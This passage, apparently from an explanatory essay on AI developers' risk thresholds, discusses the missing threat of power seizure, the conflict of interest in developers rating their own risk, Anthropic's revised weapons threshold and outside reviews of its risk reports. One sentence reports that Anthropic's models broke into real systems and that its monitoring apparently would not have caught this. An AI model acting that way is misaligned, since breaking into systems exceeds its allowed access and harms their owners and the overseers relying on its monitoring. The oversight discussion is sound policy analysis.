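The most obvious gap in the thresholds is seizure of power. Anthropic comes closest to covering it. It mentions shifts of power within nations and wants controls on its own chief executive, but it treats the danger as a result of automated research rather than rating it as a separate threat. A president who took control using ordinary AI systems and arguably legal orders would trigger few of the thresholds.

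One practical explanation is that developers build their thresholds around what a model can do. Testers can ask a model about viruses or give it a network to attack, but they can't test whether a future president will ignore the courts. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable therefore favours biological risks over political ones, regardless of which are larger. It is also fair to argue that constitutions and elections, not AI safety policies, should restrain governments.

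The other explanation is that the people who write the lists would have to include themselves as possible threats. A government has little reason to do that, and a ruling party with no legal opposition has even less. Exemptions in AI laws support this explanation. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's law exempts lawful federal activity. For similar reasons, no list has a separate entry for AI that makes nuclear war more likely.

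### Who checks the ratings

A developer that rates its own risk has a conflict of interest, because a high rating could delay a product or attract regulators. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the scaling policy normally decide whether a risk report is adequate. The company also thinks a developer should eventually restrict insiders' access, including the chief executive's.

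Developers also write and revise the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons to follow the threat more closely (Anthropic 2026). The threshold had covered AI that could significantly help a well-resourced team, and it now covers AI that could replace the scarce expertise such a team would otherwise need, which perhaps a few hundred specialists have. A model that made an existing team much faster without replacing a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Mowshowitz calls replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering nothing else. He expects developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

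Anthropic's risk reports are subject to some checks. The company promises to show unredacted versions to at least 200 employees, who can report concerns anonymously. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews since April 2026, although Mowshowitz notes that it didn't request one for the August report. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. METR reviewed the February section anyway, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. METR hopes to limit that power to redactions in future.

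Williams and Freund note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that the company's answers gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

However, Anthropic published much of the evidence that its critics use, and it raised ratings that it could have left alone. Those ratings deserve more trust than ones that stay low, because raising them went against the company's interest. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the reports but now thinks they contain a good deal of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

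Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could catch a badly designed survey or a filter that nobody had switched on, but they would be much less able to correct a list of threats that omits the government whose law they are enforcing.
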